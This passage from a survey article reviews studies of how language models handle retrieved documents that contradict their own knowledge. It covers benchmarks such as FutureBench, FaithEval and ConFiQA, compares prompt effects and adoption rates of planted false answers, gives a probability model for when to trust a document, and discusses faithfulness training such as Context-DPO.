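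Huang and colleagues built RedditQA for this study from false claims that people had posted on Reddit. GPT-4o wrote multiple-choice questions about the claims, and human annotators checked the questions and answers against authoritative sources. GPT-4o answered 84.1% of the questions correctly without documents but only 12.5% after reading the mistaken posts. The ordinary prompt included an instruction to use the document, which may have lowered the second score. Still, the human mistakes misled GPT-4o about as badly as the falsehoods it had written for other datasets.

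The correction needs two answers per question and access to token probabilities, which some providers don't offer. Huang and colleagues also tried telling the model that the document might be wrong and putting the document after the question. Averaged over true and false documents in all six sets, this prompt raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 51.7% to 68.9%, compared with 58.4% for the token-probability correction. On ClashEval, it improved GPT-4o-mini's accuracy with both true and false documents. Llama 3 8B gained much less, rising from 51.0% to 55.7%, and its accuracy with true documents fell on all six sets.

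## How often recent models accept false documents, and what changes the rate

In ClashEval, GPT-4o, a model from 2024, accepted 60.8% of the false answers when it knew the right ones. Tests of newer models have found rates from about 5% to 100%. Much of that range comes from the instructions in the prompt, which can greatly change how the same model treats the same false document.

*FutureBench* (Lai and Huang, 2026) studied this effect with 3,629 English questions about dated news events. Of these, 1,827 concern events from January 2020 to April 2024, before the training cutoffs of the five models that answered them. The other 1,802 concern events from November 2024 to April 2026, after the cutoffs of those five models and of a sixth, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which answered only the later questions.

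For each question, Gemini 3 Flash wrote three news-style passages of similar length. One supports the right answer, one supports a false answer, and one contains neither. For example, when the question is whom Joe Biden nominated in December 2020 to lead the US health department, the right answer is Xavier Becerra and the false passage names Julian Castro. Gemini wrote 96.8% of the false passages from scratch, so they should contain few of the contradictions that result from swapping a name in an existing passage.

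A no-document probe first showed which questions each model knew. The model then answered with one passage at a time, under several prompts. Three of them matter most:

- The baseline prompt warns that the passage may be incorrect and asks for the answer the model believes when the two conflict.
- The checking prompt, called Verify, asks the model to check the passage and then either answer mainly from it or abstain.
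- The warning prompt, called Adversarial-Aware, warns that the passage may be deliberately misleading and gives the model's own knowledge precedence.

The table shows how often each model gave the planted answer after reading the false passage, in percent, for the events before the cutoff.

| Model | Known questions, of 1,825 | All: baseline | All: checking | All: warning | Known: baseline | Known: checking | Known: warning |
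|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 749 | 79.9 | 86.8 | 52.7 | 63.2 | 79.6 | 29.8 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 959 | 80.8 | 86.8 | 64.1 | 70.0 | 82.3 | 47.8 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 1,091 | 82.1 | 91.6 | 66.0 | 74.1 | 89.0 | 53.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 1,422 | 42.7 | 74.8 | 22.0 | 33.1 | 70.4 | 12.9 |
| o4-mini | 1,139 | 33.9 | 87.0 | 25.2 | 21.9 | 82.3 | 13.8 |

(The warning rates for all questions and the checking rates for known questions follow by arithmetic from the group sizes and rates that Lai and Huang report.)

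The three "All" columns include questions that the model couldn't answer by itself, so they reflect both how many questions it could answer and how readily it abandoned those answers. GPT-5.1 could answer 78% of the questions by itself and DeepSeek-V3 only 41%. If DeepSeek-V3 had also been able to answer 78%, and its rates on known and unknown questions had each stayed the same, its baseline rate would have been about 69% instead of 80%. This difference in knowledge therefore accounts for roughly 10 of the 37 points between the two models. The "Known" columns are the better measure of whether a document overrides an answer the model could already give.

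### Why asking for a check backfired

When given the false passage about Biden's nominee, o4-mini answered "Becerra" under the baseline prompt and "Castro" under the checking prompt. Across the earlier events, 976 of its responses switched to the planted answer and six switched away from it. The baseline answer had been correct in 707 of the 976 cases.

The checking prompt instructs the model to check whether the passage is relevant and consistent and contains enough evidence. A fluent false report passes all three checks. The model may use its own knowledge to spot "obvious contradictions", but the prompt then gives it only two options, to answer from the passage or to abstain. The prompt does not clearly allow the model to answer "Becerra" from its own knowledge.

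The checking prompt therefore adds a check and also makes the passage the main source, whereas the baseline favours the model's own belief. Lai and Huang tried to separate the effects of these two changes with further prompts on 902 of the later questions. One makes the passage the main source without adding a check, and another asks the model to weigh both sources but prefer its own knowledge. The rates are again the percentage of planted answers.

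| Model | Baseline | Weigh both, knowledge first | Passage first, no check | Passage first, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 95.1 | 94.6 | 97.0 | 92.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.7 | 92.0 | 96.7 | 79.2 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 95.1 | 94.5 | 97.5 | 95.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | 93.6 | 92.7 | 97.0 | 92.8 |
| o4-mini | 82.3 | 69.0 | 97.3 | 95.6 |

Telling the models to prioritize the passage made all five adopt false answers more often, and adding the check then lowered the rate in all five. For Llama 4 Maverick, the check removed more false answers than the priority rule had added. For o4-mini, the priority rule added 15 points and the check removed less than two. On this evidence, the harm comes from the priority rule, while the check helps by an amount that varies widely between models.

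This explanation is less certain for the earlier events, where the damage was greatest, because no model answered those with the passage-first prompt. The prompts also differ in more than one way. For instance, only the version without a check lets a model fall back on its own knowledge if the passage lacks an answer.

The explanation fits the results of two other checking prompts less well. Both allowed o4-mini to answer from its own knowledge if the passage seemed unreliable, but it adopted the planted answer for 89.5% and 93.0% of the 902 questions, compared with 82.3% under the baseline. Perhaps the model is more likely to rely on a passage that has passed the check.

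Asking a model in general terms for the truth may not be enough either. *When Context Misleads*, a 2026 paper on a different decoding method, found that explicitly telling models to seek the truth didn't stop them from following false documents. One model's score on the CounterFact dataset fell from 92.8% without documents to 36.0% with misleading ones.

#### The effect on true passages

The checking prompt also made the models worse at using true passages. On the earlier events, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 92.3% to 62.5% and o4-mini's from 85.8% to 64.2%, while the other three models lost between 18 and 22 points. Most of the lost answers became abstentions. On a question about a caucus that two members of Congress tried to form in 2021, o4-mini answered correctly under the baseline whether it read the true passage or the false one. Under the checking prompt, it abstained after reading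 the true passage and gave the planted name after reading the false one.

The check rejected true passages more often than false ones, which may be partly because the true passages state their answers less clearly. On the later events, about which the models knew almost nothing, DeepSeek-V3 under the baseline gave the planted answer from 93.4% of the false passages but the right answer from only 82.7% of the true ones. Three other models showed a gap in the same direction. Automatic checks of the passages confirmed that the answer appeared in the text, which doesn't guarantee that the text supports it, and Lai and Huang collected no human judgements. Some of the abstentions may therefore have been reasonable.

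The warning prompt did much better, lowering adoption in all five models on the earlier events while keeping accuracy with true passages within one point of the baseline. GPT-5.1 had replaced 552 correct answers with planted ones under the checking prompt, and the warning prompt restored 546 of them. For o4-mini, it restored 611 of 707 such answers.

Such a prompt suits those earlier questions because a model's memory of a past event rarely goes out of date. Telling a model to put its own knowledge first could do more harm with questions about current office-holders or prices. On the 902 later questions, the warning lowered o4-mini's adoption rate from 82.3% to 75.2% and its accuracy with true passages by 2.5 points. Asking o4-mini to answer from memory first and then compare its answer with the passage didn't lower the adoption rate, which was 84.1%.

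### Events after the cutoff

For the full set of later events, baseline adoption was 71.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 80.5% for o4-mini and between 88.8% and 94.1% for the other four models. GPT-5.1's rate rose from 42.7% on the earlier events to 92.0% on the later ones.

GPT-5.1 had not become more likely to accept false passages on questions it could already answer. Without passages, the six models answered between 1.3% and 10.0% of the later questions correctly, so they rarely had an answer that could contradict the passage. A false report of an unfamiliar event looks much like a true one, so a model that rejected false reports would usually have to reject true ones too. Under the checking prompt, Claude 3.7 Sonnet rejected more of both. Its adoption rate fell to 60.9%, but of the 247 planted answers it dropped, 243 became abstentions and only four became correct answers. Its accuracy with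 true passages fell from 71.6% to 56.0%.

An average over all 3,629 questions would hide this difference. On questions about earlier events, the reader model could often have avoided the error, and a better prompt recovered many of the answers. Questions about later events require a more reliable document collection or a second source.

The dates are only a rough guide to what a model knows. Without a passage, o4-mini correctly answered a later question about when Microsoft ended support for Windows 10 (October 14, 2025). Under the checking prompt, it switched to the false date in the document.

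GPT-5.1 also often failed to abstain when the passage did not contain the answer. For the later events, it abstained on 59.7% of these passages under the baseline prompt. It could answer only 4.6% of the questions from memory, so many of the answers it did give must have been unsupported.

### From 100% to 5% with the same sentence

Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, tested GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two models that also appear in *FutureBench*. The questions came from PopQA, and the false document was a single sentence, such as one naming David Nutter instead of Gus Trikonis as the director of the film *Supercock*. The next table shows the percentage of planted answers under five prompts.

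| Prompt | Questions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 4 Maverick | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False sentence, then question | 450 | 98.4 | 99.1 | 97.6 | 84.7 | 96.0 |
| Same, with the model's earlier answer quoted | 450 | 98.2 | 94.2 | 97.1 | 70.0 | 80.2 |
| Same, with the earlier answer as a real previous turn | 444 | 84.0 | 85.1 | 96.0 | 72.5 | 53.4 |
| Answer only from the document | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
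| Answer from own knowledge, not the document | 100 | 6.1 | 7.6 | 11.8 | 50.6 | 70.8 |

The last two rows use the same questions and false sentences, so the instruction to ignore the document caused the fall of more than 88 points for the three commercial models. Llama and DeepSeek followed that instruction much less reliably.

The percentages in the last row need correcting before comparison with other rates. Jeripity Venkata also breaks down these results by how well known each question's subject is, and the two sets of figures agree only if the published percentages exclude responses that matched neither answer. Gemini, for example, gave the planted answer to six of the 100 questions, but its published rate is 11.8%, which is six out of 51. Over all 100 questions, the rates are 5% each for GPT-5.5 and Claude, 6% for Gemini, 41% for Llama and 63% for DeepSeek.

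The table covers both questions that a model had answered correctly without a document and questions that it hadn't, but lack of knowledge doesn't explain the high rates. Jeripity Venkata reports the first group separately for the second prompt, which quotes the model's own earlier answer. In that group, GPT-5.5 adopted the planted answer on 98.2% of 279 questions, Claude on 93.2% of 234, Gemini on 96.2% of 208, DeepSeek on 77.5% of 178 and Llama on 56.6% of 221.

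These rates are strikingly high, and the form of the prompt probably contributes. The prompt is an assertion followed by a question, with no source for the claim and no instruction about errors. A model could take the assertion as a premise that the user wants it to accept. GPT-5.5 and Claude kept their own answers more often when those answers appeared as real turns in the conversation and the prompt introduced the assertion as a new source that disagreed.

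Familiarity then made a difference too. With its own answer in the conversation, GPT-5.5 adopted 94.6% of the false answers about the third of subjects with the fewest Wikipedia page views, and 71.0% for the third with the most. (The paper's discussion attaches the 94.6% to the best-known subjects, which contradicts its own results table.)

The low rates in the last row aren't evidence that a model can recognise a false document, because the model was instructed to disregard the document whatever it contained. The experiment also had no true documents, so we don't know how much the instruction would hurt performance when the document is true. *FutureBench* is more informative because it tested the warning prompt on both true and false passages.

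### Adding a true document

In practice, models often receive a false document alongside an accurate one. In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) measured how much the accurate document helps, using 959 multiple-choice questions with an option for insufficient information. They tested six open models of 8 to 32 billion parameters and counted only the questions that each model answered correctly without context. The prompt contained no instructions on how to use the documents.

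When given only a false document, the models gave the planted answer in 75.4% of cases on average, ranging from 63.7% for Qwen3-8B to 85.4% for Qwen3-32B. The larger Qwen models were more easily misled than the smallest one. Adding a document with the right answer reduced the average to 21.0%.

The rate was 3.9% when the true document came before the false one and 38.1% when it came after. Both documents followed the question in this prompt, so the first was also nearest to the question. This fits the earlier experiments with Llama 2, in which the answer helped most when it was next to the question, although in those experiments the question came last.

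Wang and colleagues also included true documents about something slightly different, such as a state's minimum wage in the wrong year. Alone, these documents led the models to the same wrong answers in 29.3% of cases, but in only 0.9% when the right document was also present. A model can accept both documents and still answer correctly, because a document about another year doesn't directly contradict the right one as a false document does.

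The adoption rate they measured also depends heavily on which questions count as known. On a sample of 200 questions, they repeated the no-document test with the answer options in three different orders. When they kept only the questions that a model got right every time, the adoption rate for false documents fell from 71.1% to 55.3%. Some of the answers that false documents seemed to override in the looser test must therefore have been lucky guesses or weakly held. *FutureBench* counts a question as known after one correct answer without documents, so its rates for known questions may be too high for the same reason, though guessing is harder without answer options.

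Telling the models to answer only from documents that apply to the question, and to abstain when documents conflict, had mixed effects. The rate at which they accepted a lone false document fell only to 69.4%, which is unsurprising because the instruction also told them not to use outside knowledge to correct documents. When given one true and one false document, the models abstained in 44.5% of cases, up from 1.7%. But their accuracy when given only a true document fell from 98.7% to 91.3%.

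*Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) reports that, when all the context was false, two older models often abandoned a correct answer: GPT-4o in 56.8% of cases and Llama 3.1 in 56.3%. These rates count any loss of the correct answer, so the models may have given the planted false answer less often.

### Does the model mention the conflict?

A user who reads "Julian Castro" cannot tell that the model would have answered "Xavier Becerra" without the document. Adopting a false answer would do less harm if the model mentioned the disagreement. Lai and Huang tested this on 31 later questions for which o4-mini had abandoned a correct answer under the checking prompt. They asked it to state its prior knowledge, compare that with the passage and then answer. In 27 cases, it still gave the false answer and neither mentioned its earlier answer nor flagged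 a conflict.

*Choosing a Side Is Not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) focuses on disclosure. The study tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It used only questions that each model answered correctly at least 80% of the time without a document, which is a stricter filter than requiring a single correct answer.

Most of the questions were on psychology, economics and health, and came from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. A language model expanded one of the wrong options into a confidently worded document with references. One question describes a man with a stab wound to the chest, swollen neck veins and inaudible heart sounds. The correct treatment is to drain fluid from around the heart, but the document recommends draining the space around the lungs. The multiple-choice test also used two older conflict datasets,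 ConflictQA and FaithEval.

The models had to write two to four sentences of justification and then choose an answer. They chose the document's answer in most cases on every set except FaithEval, whose false claims are more obvious. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 kept their own answers most often, while Gemini 3.5 Flash behaved more like the two open models. Luo and colleagues published the rates for each model only as charts, so exact figures aren't available.

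Every prompt contained a conflict, but only about a third of the responses flagged it. GPT-5.4 did so most often. The psychology questions misled the models most and drew the fewest flags.

Models that flagged a conflict in the justification usually kept their own answer. The more common failure was silent adoption, where a model gives the document's answer without mentioning any disagreement. In flagged adoption, which was most visible in Gemini and Qwen, the model points out the problem but gives the document's answer anyway. The user still gets a wrong answer, but also a reason to check it.

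A model that doesn't mention the conflict in its answer may still have detected it. Gemini and the two open models flagged it considerably more often in their reasoning than in the justification shown to the user. Many chat interfaces hide the reasoning by default, so their users would never see those warnings. Claude flagged the conflict more often in its justification than in its reasoning. The reasoning therefore doesn't include everything a model has detected, and a developer who monitored only that text would undercount Claude's warnings.

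#### Documents inside ordinary requests

Luo and colleagues then placed the same kind of document inside a request for help. In the stab wound case, the low-stakes task is to expand personal study notes, and the high-stakes task is to update an emergency department's protocol. Claude Opus 4.8 judged whether each response carried out the task and whether it flagged the error.

GPT-5.4 usually completed the task, and it corrected the claim more often than the other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 refused high-stakes requests more often, but was less likely to flag a conflict when it did comply. Both became somewhat more cautious when the stakes were high, while the other three models barely changed.

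The models flagged false documents less often as the documents became more plausible, from nearly every response for the least plausible to about a quarter for the most plausible. This result is partly circular because the five tested models also supplied the plausibility ratings, and a model that misses an error will tend to rate the document as plausible and fail to flag it. Still, the pattern matches ClashEval, where models accepted small errors more readily than absurd ones.

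One possible remedy is an answer format that requires the model to disclose conflicts. *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026) has the model report the answer in the context, the answer from its own knowledge, and whether the two conflict. A conflict warning accompanied 49.7% of the remaining wrong answers from a Qwen model and 38.3% of those from a Llama model. The format also raised false alarms on 12.7% and 14.2%, respectively, of the records whose context was right. If most documents in a collection are accurate, false alarms could easily outnumber useful warnings, and users may learn to ignore both.

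### The newest models

Apparently no one has published a test of whether GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 adopts a document's false answer to a question it can answer correctly without the document. Wang and colleagues used both models to screen their questions and used GPT-6 Astra to help word the documents, but they did not test either model.

The closest available result is for Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) asked the model for the colour code of an invented item and allowed it to abstain. Because the item was invented, a false record contradicted nothing in the model's training. When a tool call returned the false record, the model gave the false code in 14 of 24 trials, and in 7 of 24 when Bronder repeated the experiment four days later. When the same kind of claim appeared in one of the model's own earlier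 messages, it never gave the false code.

In another version, the prompt announced the records in advance and asked the model to inspect them. The false code appeared in 57 of 60 answers when it was in the tool result and in all 60 when it was in plain text. The announcement and the placement in the prompt evidently mattered more than whether the claim came from a tool.

Labelling the record as unchecked didn't help. With the label, the model gave false codes in 15 of 24 trials, and when the record was true, its correct answers fell from 11 of 12 to 3 of 12. In a separate run with a reliable checking tool, the model used the tool every time and gave no false codes in 96 trials. Bronder also changed other parts of the prompt in that run, so the tool may not explain the whole result, but it makes sense to give the model an independent source when it has no knowledge to check the document against.

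### Comparing the rates

The next table gives the main rates, in percent, at which models accept a false document. The model saw no true document on the same question unless the prompt column lists one.

| Model | Test | Prompt | Questions counted | False answer adopted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | FutureBench, earlier events | Give the answer it believes | 1,422 known | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | FutureBench, earlier events | Check the passage, answer from it | 1,422 known | 70.4 |
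| GPT-5.1 | FutureBench, earlier events | Warning, own knowledge first | 1,422 known | 12.9 |
| o4-mini | FutureBench, earlier events | Give the answer it believes | 1,139 known | 21.9 |
| o4-mini | FutureBench, earlier events | Check the passage, answer from it | 1,139 known | 82.3 |
| o4-mini | FutureBench, earlier events | Warning, own knowledge first | 1,139 known | 13.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | FutureBench, earlier events | Give the answer it believes | 749 known | 63.2 |
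| Llama 4 Maverick | FutureBench, earlier events | Give the answer it believes | 959 known | 70.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | PopQA | Own answer quoted, no instruction | 178 known | 77.5 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | PopQA | Own answer quoted, no instruction | 221 known | 56.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | PopQA | Own answer quoted, no instruction | 279 known | 98.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | PopQA | Own answer quoted, no instruction | 234 known | 93.2 |
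| Gemini 2.5 Flash | PopQA | Own answer quoted, no instruction | 208 known | 96.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | PopQA | Use own knowledge, not the document | 100 known and unknown | 5 |
| Six open models, mean | MisleadQA | No instruction | 388–512 known per model | 75.4 |
| Six open models, mean | MisleadQA | No instruction, true document added | 387–512 known per model | 21.0 |
| GPT-5.1 | FutureBench, later events | Give the answer it believes | 1,802, about 95% unknown | 92.0 |
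| Claude Opus 5 | Invented codes | Records announced, plain text | 60, none knowable | 100 |

The safest comparison is between prompts for one model on the earlier FutureBench events, because the questions and passages are identical. The two MisleadQA rows are nearly as safe to compare, since the true document is the main difference. Results for different models on the same test with the same prompt are roughly comparable, but each model has its own set of known questions, and a model that knows more will have more obscure facts in its set.

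Rates from different tests shouldn't be ranked against each other. DeepSeek V3's rate is 14 points higher on the PopQA test than on FutureBench, while Llama 4 Maverick's is 13 points lower, which reverses their order. Nor do the rates of 33.1% for GPT-5.1 and 98.2% for GPT-5.5 show that the newer model accepts false documents more readily, because the FutureBench prompt asked for the answer the model believed and the PopQA prompt gave no such instruction. The last two rows should be read separately because they measure how readily a model accepts claims about things it mostly could not have known.

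## Whether a model should follow its documents or its own knowledge

Benchmarks differ in which response to a false document they score as correct. RGB and ClashEval give credit for the true answer, whereas *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2025) gives credit for the document's answer. In one *FaithEval* example, the document states that wood is magnetic and the question is why a tree branch floats on water. The answer scored as correct is "Wood is magnetic", not "Wood is buoyant".

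FaithEval measures whether a response agrees with the context (faithfulness), while RGB's counterfactual test measures whether it is factually correct. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a response that is correct but unfaithful. A document says that the most recent Summer Olympics took place in Cape Town, and the user asks where, according to the document, the 2024 Games took place. "Paris" is true, but *HalluLens* classes it as a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

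### FaithEval and its scoring rule

FaithEval has about 4,900 questions in three parts:

- In the unanswerable part (2,400 questions), a language model edited a passage to remove the answer. The expected response is "unknown".
- In the inconsistent part (1,500 questions), the prompt contains the original passage and an edited copy with a different answer. For example, the tiger in *Life of Pi* is called Richard Parker in one and William Shakespeare in the other. The expected response is "conflict".
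- In the counterfactual part (1,000 questions), a language model wrote several paragraphs in support of a wrong option for a school science question. The expected response is that wrong option.

All three parts tell the model to answer "using only the information provided in the context". The first two also tell it when to write "unknown" or "conflict".

Ming and colleagues tested 18 models released by September 2024. Accuracy on the unanswerable part was 13.6 to 68.4 points lower than on the original passages. The largest drop was for Phi-3-medium, a 14-billion-parameter Microsoft model, which fell from 75.8% to 7.4%. The best model from each of seven organisations scored between 30.3% and 76.8% on the three parts combined. On the counterfactual part, according to Bang and colleagues, models often reverted to common knowledge instead of following the passage.

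Later users of FaithEval have treated its counterfactual part in different ways. *aiXamine* (2025), a set of safety tests, keeps it and gives credit for following the false premise. *Thomson* (2026), a report on a model intended partly for legal work, uses only the other two parts. Luo, Rath and colleagues counted models' rejection of FaithEval's false claims as resistance to false documents, but those responses would be wrong under the benchmark's own rule.

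The following table shows how four possible responses to the question about the branch score under the three rules, assuming the model already knew the right answer.

| Response | FaithEval | RGB | ClashEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Wood is magnetic." | Correct | Wrong | Wrong |
| "Wood is buoyant." | Wrong | Right answer, no error detected | Right |
| "The document says that wood is magnetic, which is false. Wood is buoyant." | Correct | Right answer, error detected | Right |
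| "The document contains factual errors." | Wrong | Error detected but not corrected | Wrong |

The third response passes every test, but it passes FaithEval only because FaithEval counts a response as correct if it mentions the expected answer, even when, as here, the response denies that answer.

Part of the disagreement comes from the prompts. FaithEval tells the model to answer only from the context, while RGB tells the model that documents may contain errors and asks for a correction. A model that follows each prompt's instructions could do well on both benchmarks, and a low score on either may only mean that the model ignored the instruction.

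### Reasons to follow the document and reasons to object

The simplest reason for a model to follow its documents is that they contain knowledge it lacks, which the RGB paper concedes is the assumption behind RAG. A document may be private or newer than the model. A model that knows the usual notice period in employment contracts has no grounds for correcting the notice period in a particular one. The user may also have stipulated the facts, as in a novel or a hypothetical case. A question that begins "according to the document" is about what the document says, whether or not it is true.

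Models may also keep their own answers when they should follow the document. *From Internal Conflict to Contextual Adaptation of Language Models* (2024) reports that added context changes a model's answer more easily for facts that are unlikely to change than for facts that change over time or that people dispute. Yet a document that contradicts the model is more likely to be an update, and less likely to be wrong, when the fact changes over time.

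The case for objecting is that most people ask questions to learn about the world. In May 2024, Google's search engine told users to add glue to pizza sauce and to eat one rock a day. Both answers would have passed a faithfulness test because, as *Don't Pick a Winner* points out, they were faithful to retrieved pages, a forum joke and a satirical article.

A model can compromise by answering from the document and stating the conflict with its own knowledge, as in "The handbook gives a maximum dose of 45 mg, but I would have expected 30 mg." The user can then check the figure, and the answer is still correct if the handbook is right. Bang and colleagues say that the priority between instructions and facts should depend on the application. This compromise suits applications where the developer can't tell in advance which should take priority.

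It has drawbacks too. False alarms are common, as the earlier results for *Don't Pick a Winner* showed, and a program that passes the answer on to another program may need a single value. Even for a human reader, the model has to put one answer first. Many users will act on that answer, so it should be the one more likely to be right.

### When the document is more likely to be right

Suppose the model's own answer is right with probability a and the document's answer with probability b, and that the two are independent. The document is right and the model wrong with probability b(1 − a). The reverse happens with probability a(1 − b). If the two disagree and exactly one is right, then

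P(document right) = b(1 − a) / [b(1 − a) + a(1 − b)]

Let a be the share of the time the model is right and b the share of the time the collection is right. When the model and a document conflict and one of them is right, the document is more likely to be right if b(1 − a) is larger than a(1 − b). Both sides contain −ab, so this reduces to b > a. If the model is right 60% of the time and the collection 95%, the two products are 0.38 and 0.03, and the document is right in 93% of such conflicts. If the model is right 95% of the time and the collection 80%, the products are 0.04 and 0.19, and the document is right in only 17%.

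A model that is right 95% of the time should therefore follow its own knowledge over a collection that is right 80% of the time. A model with middling knowledge should nearly always follow a well-kept collection, even though it will then repeat some falsehoods it could have corrected.

The document and the model can also both be wrong. If the model is right 30% of the time (a = 0.3) and the document 50% (b = 0.5), only the document is right in 35% of cases, only the model in 15%, and neither in 35%. If their wrong answers always differ, the document is right in 0.35 / 0.85 = 41% of disagreements. It is still the better source, but if a wrong answer is penalized as much as a right one is rewarded, the system should abstain when the two disagree.

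#### Benchmarks made of false documents

Every document in RGB's counterfactual test is false, so b is 0 and the best policy is never to believe a document. FaithEval's counterfactual documents are also false, but it scores answers as if b were 1. Neither benchmark can therefore show whether a model judges documents well.

ClashEval includes true documents, but far fewer than false ones. *Don't Pick a Winner* reran it on 10,942 records, 89% of which had an altered document. GPT-4o's accuracy without documents is 46.7% (a = 0.467) and 11% of the documents are correct (b = 0.11), so the document is right in about 12% of the conflicts. In a collection where 95% of the documents are correct, it would be right in about 96%. When the two conflict, the same model should therefore favor its own answer on the benchmark and the document in that collection. A developer who picks a model by its total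 ClashEval score is picking one for a collection in which nearly nine in ten documents are false.

Separate scores for true and false documents avoid this problem, because the developer can weight them by the reliability of the actual collection.

#### Where independence fails

A model and a document are rarely independent, since the model may have learned from the same web pages that the retriever searches. Let a be the probability that the model is right, b the probability that the document is right, and c the probability that both are right. The document alone is then right with probability b − c and the model alone with probability a − c, so the document is more likely to be right in a conflict whenever b > a. The overlap changes only how confident we can be in that choice. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.9, the document is right in 69% of the conflicts if the sources are independent (c = 0.72)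 and in 86% if c is 0.78. Agreement is weaker evidence when the model and document share sources, because both can repeat the same error.

A more serious problem is that averages hide differences between questions. For example, a model might be right 98% of the time on famous subjects and 30% on obscure ones, while the documents are right 95% and 90% of the time. When the two conflict on a famous subject, the document is right only 28% of the time. But if the questions are split evenly between famous and obscure subjects, the averages (64% for the model and 92.5% for the documents) favor always following the document. The probabilities therefore have to be specific to the question. The document's content matters too, since a dose of 300 mg is less credible than one of 45 mg. Someone who plants false documents will also choose which questions to target, so a collection's average reliability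 is a poor guide to its reliability on those questions.

The model also has to give its own answer before it sees the document. In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Qwen3.5-35B and Llama-3.1-8B were allowed to use their own knowledge but read a false context first. They correctly answered only 8.2% and 12.0%, respectively, of the questions they could answer correctly alone.

### Training models to follow the context

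The earliest method compared here always favors the document. In *Context-DPO*, Bi, Huang and colleagues (2024) treated models' tendency to stick to their own knowledge as a defect. They built a test called ConFiQA from facts about popular subjects on Wikipedia. GPT-4 wrote a true passage for each fact, and a program then replaced the answer. One question is who heads the state of which the English footballer Bobby Moore is a citizen. The altered passages make Moore an American and name Željko Komšić as president of the United States, so "Željko Komšić" counts as faithful and "Charles III" as stubborn.

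On questions with a single altered fact, GPT-4o gave the document's answer 12.1% of the time and the true answer 56.7%. Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model, gave the document's answer 61.5% of the time. Bi and colleagues conclude that more advanced models are less faithful. By the arithmetic above, GPT-4o's behaviour is reasonable, because a strong model's knowledge of famous people is very reliable and the altered passages are all false.

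The 12.1% is far below the 60.8% of false answers that GPT-4o adopted in ClashEval. The subjects' fame probably explains some of the gap. Bi and colleagues also don't count a response that denies the document's answer or mentions the original one, so the third response about the branch would fail their test.

Their remedy trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt x, a faithful one (y_w) and a stubborn one (y_l). Direct preference optimisation minimises the average of

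L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π₀(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π₀(y_l|x)] )

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is a frozen copy of the original, σ is the logistic function, and β controls how far the model may move from the copy. The loss falls as the faithful response becomes more probable and the stubborn one less probable, both relative to the original model. The results for single altered facts follow, in percent.

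| Model | Document's answer, before | Document's answer, after | True answer, before | True answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 61.5 | 92.3 | 25.6 | 3.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 35.8 | 69.7 | 44.3 | 12.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 39.3 | 78.6 | 40.5 | 11.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 24.0 | 74.3 | 43.3 | 11.6 |

The contrast between the two responses seems essential, because ordinary fine-tuning on the faithful responses alone raised the share of answers that followed the documents by less than two percentage points for each model.

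This training made every model much worse by the standards of RGB or ClashEval. Bi and colleagues report that it did not hurt performance on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but those questions come without documents, so they can't test whether the models became more likely to trust false ones.

#### The same question with and without the evidence

A model can score well on faithfulness by copying whatever it reads. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) try to rule this out by asking each question twice, once with a context that contains the answer and once with a nearly identical context that lacks a key fact. The model passes only if it answers correctly with the first context and abstains with the second. A correct answer from memory in the second case counts as an error because the prompt restricts the model to the context.

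Of the 39 open models tested, 35 answered when the evidence was insufficient clearly more often than they abstained when it was sufficient. The best model, Qwen3.5-9B with thinking mode on, both answered correctly with the evidence and abstained without it on 64.4% of the questions. Llama 3.3 70B answered 72.8% of the questions correctly with the evidence and abstained on 67.4% without it, but it did both on only 49.5%.

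The benchmark also contains 791 questions from ConFiQA, each with the true passage and an altered one. The table shows the results, in percent, for contexts that contain an answer. The last column gives the share of responses to the altered passage that fall into neither of the other two categories.

| Model | True passage: correct | Altered passage: its answer | Altered passage: abstained | Altered passage: another answer |
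|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 86.4 | 34.5 | 13.8 | 51.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85.5 | 42.1 | 13.3 | 44.6 |
| Qwen3.6 27B, thinking | 89.6 | 54.2 | 4.0 | 41.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 82.7 | 40.6 | 27.1 | 32.4 |

All four models used true passages well and false ones about half as well, or slightly better. Many of the answers that didn't follow a false passage were probably correct, but this benchmark counts them as wrong, whereas RGB would count them as right.

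Zhang and colleagues then trained four small models on such pairs, taken only from ordinary factual questions. On questions that need several facts, the share of pairs that Llama-3.1-8B passed rose from 30.0% to 61.0%. On the altered ConFiQA passages, which were not in the training data, it gave the false answer in 47.0% of responses, up from 29.6%. That share rose from 18.2% to 46.4% for Llama-3.2-3B, but by less than four percentage points for two Qwen models. Training a model to depend on its context can therefore make it more likely to repeat false context, even if the training data contains no falsehoods.

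### Estimating which source is right

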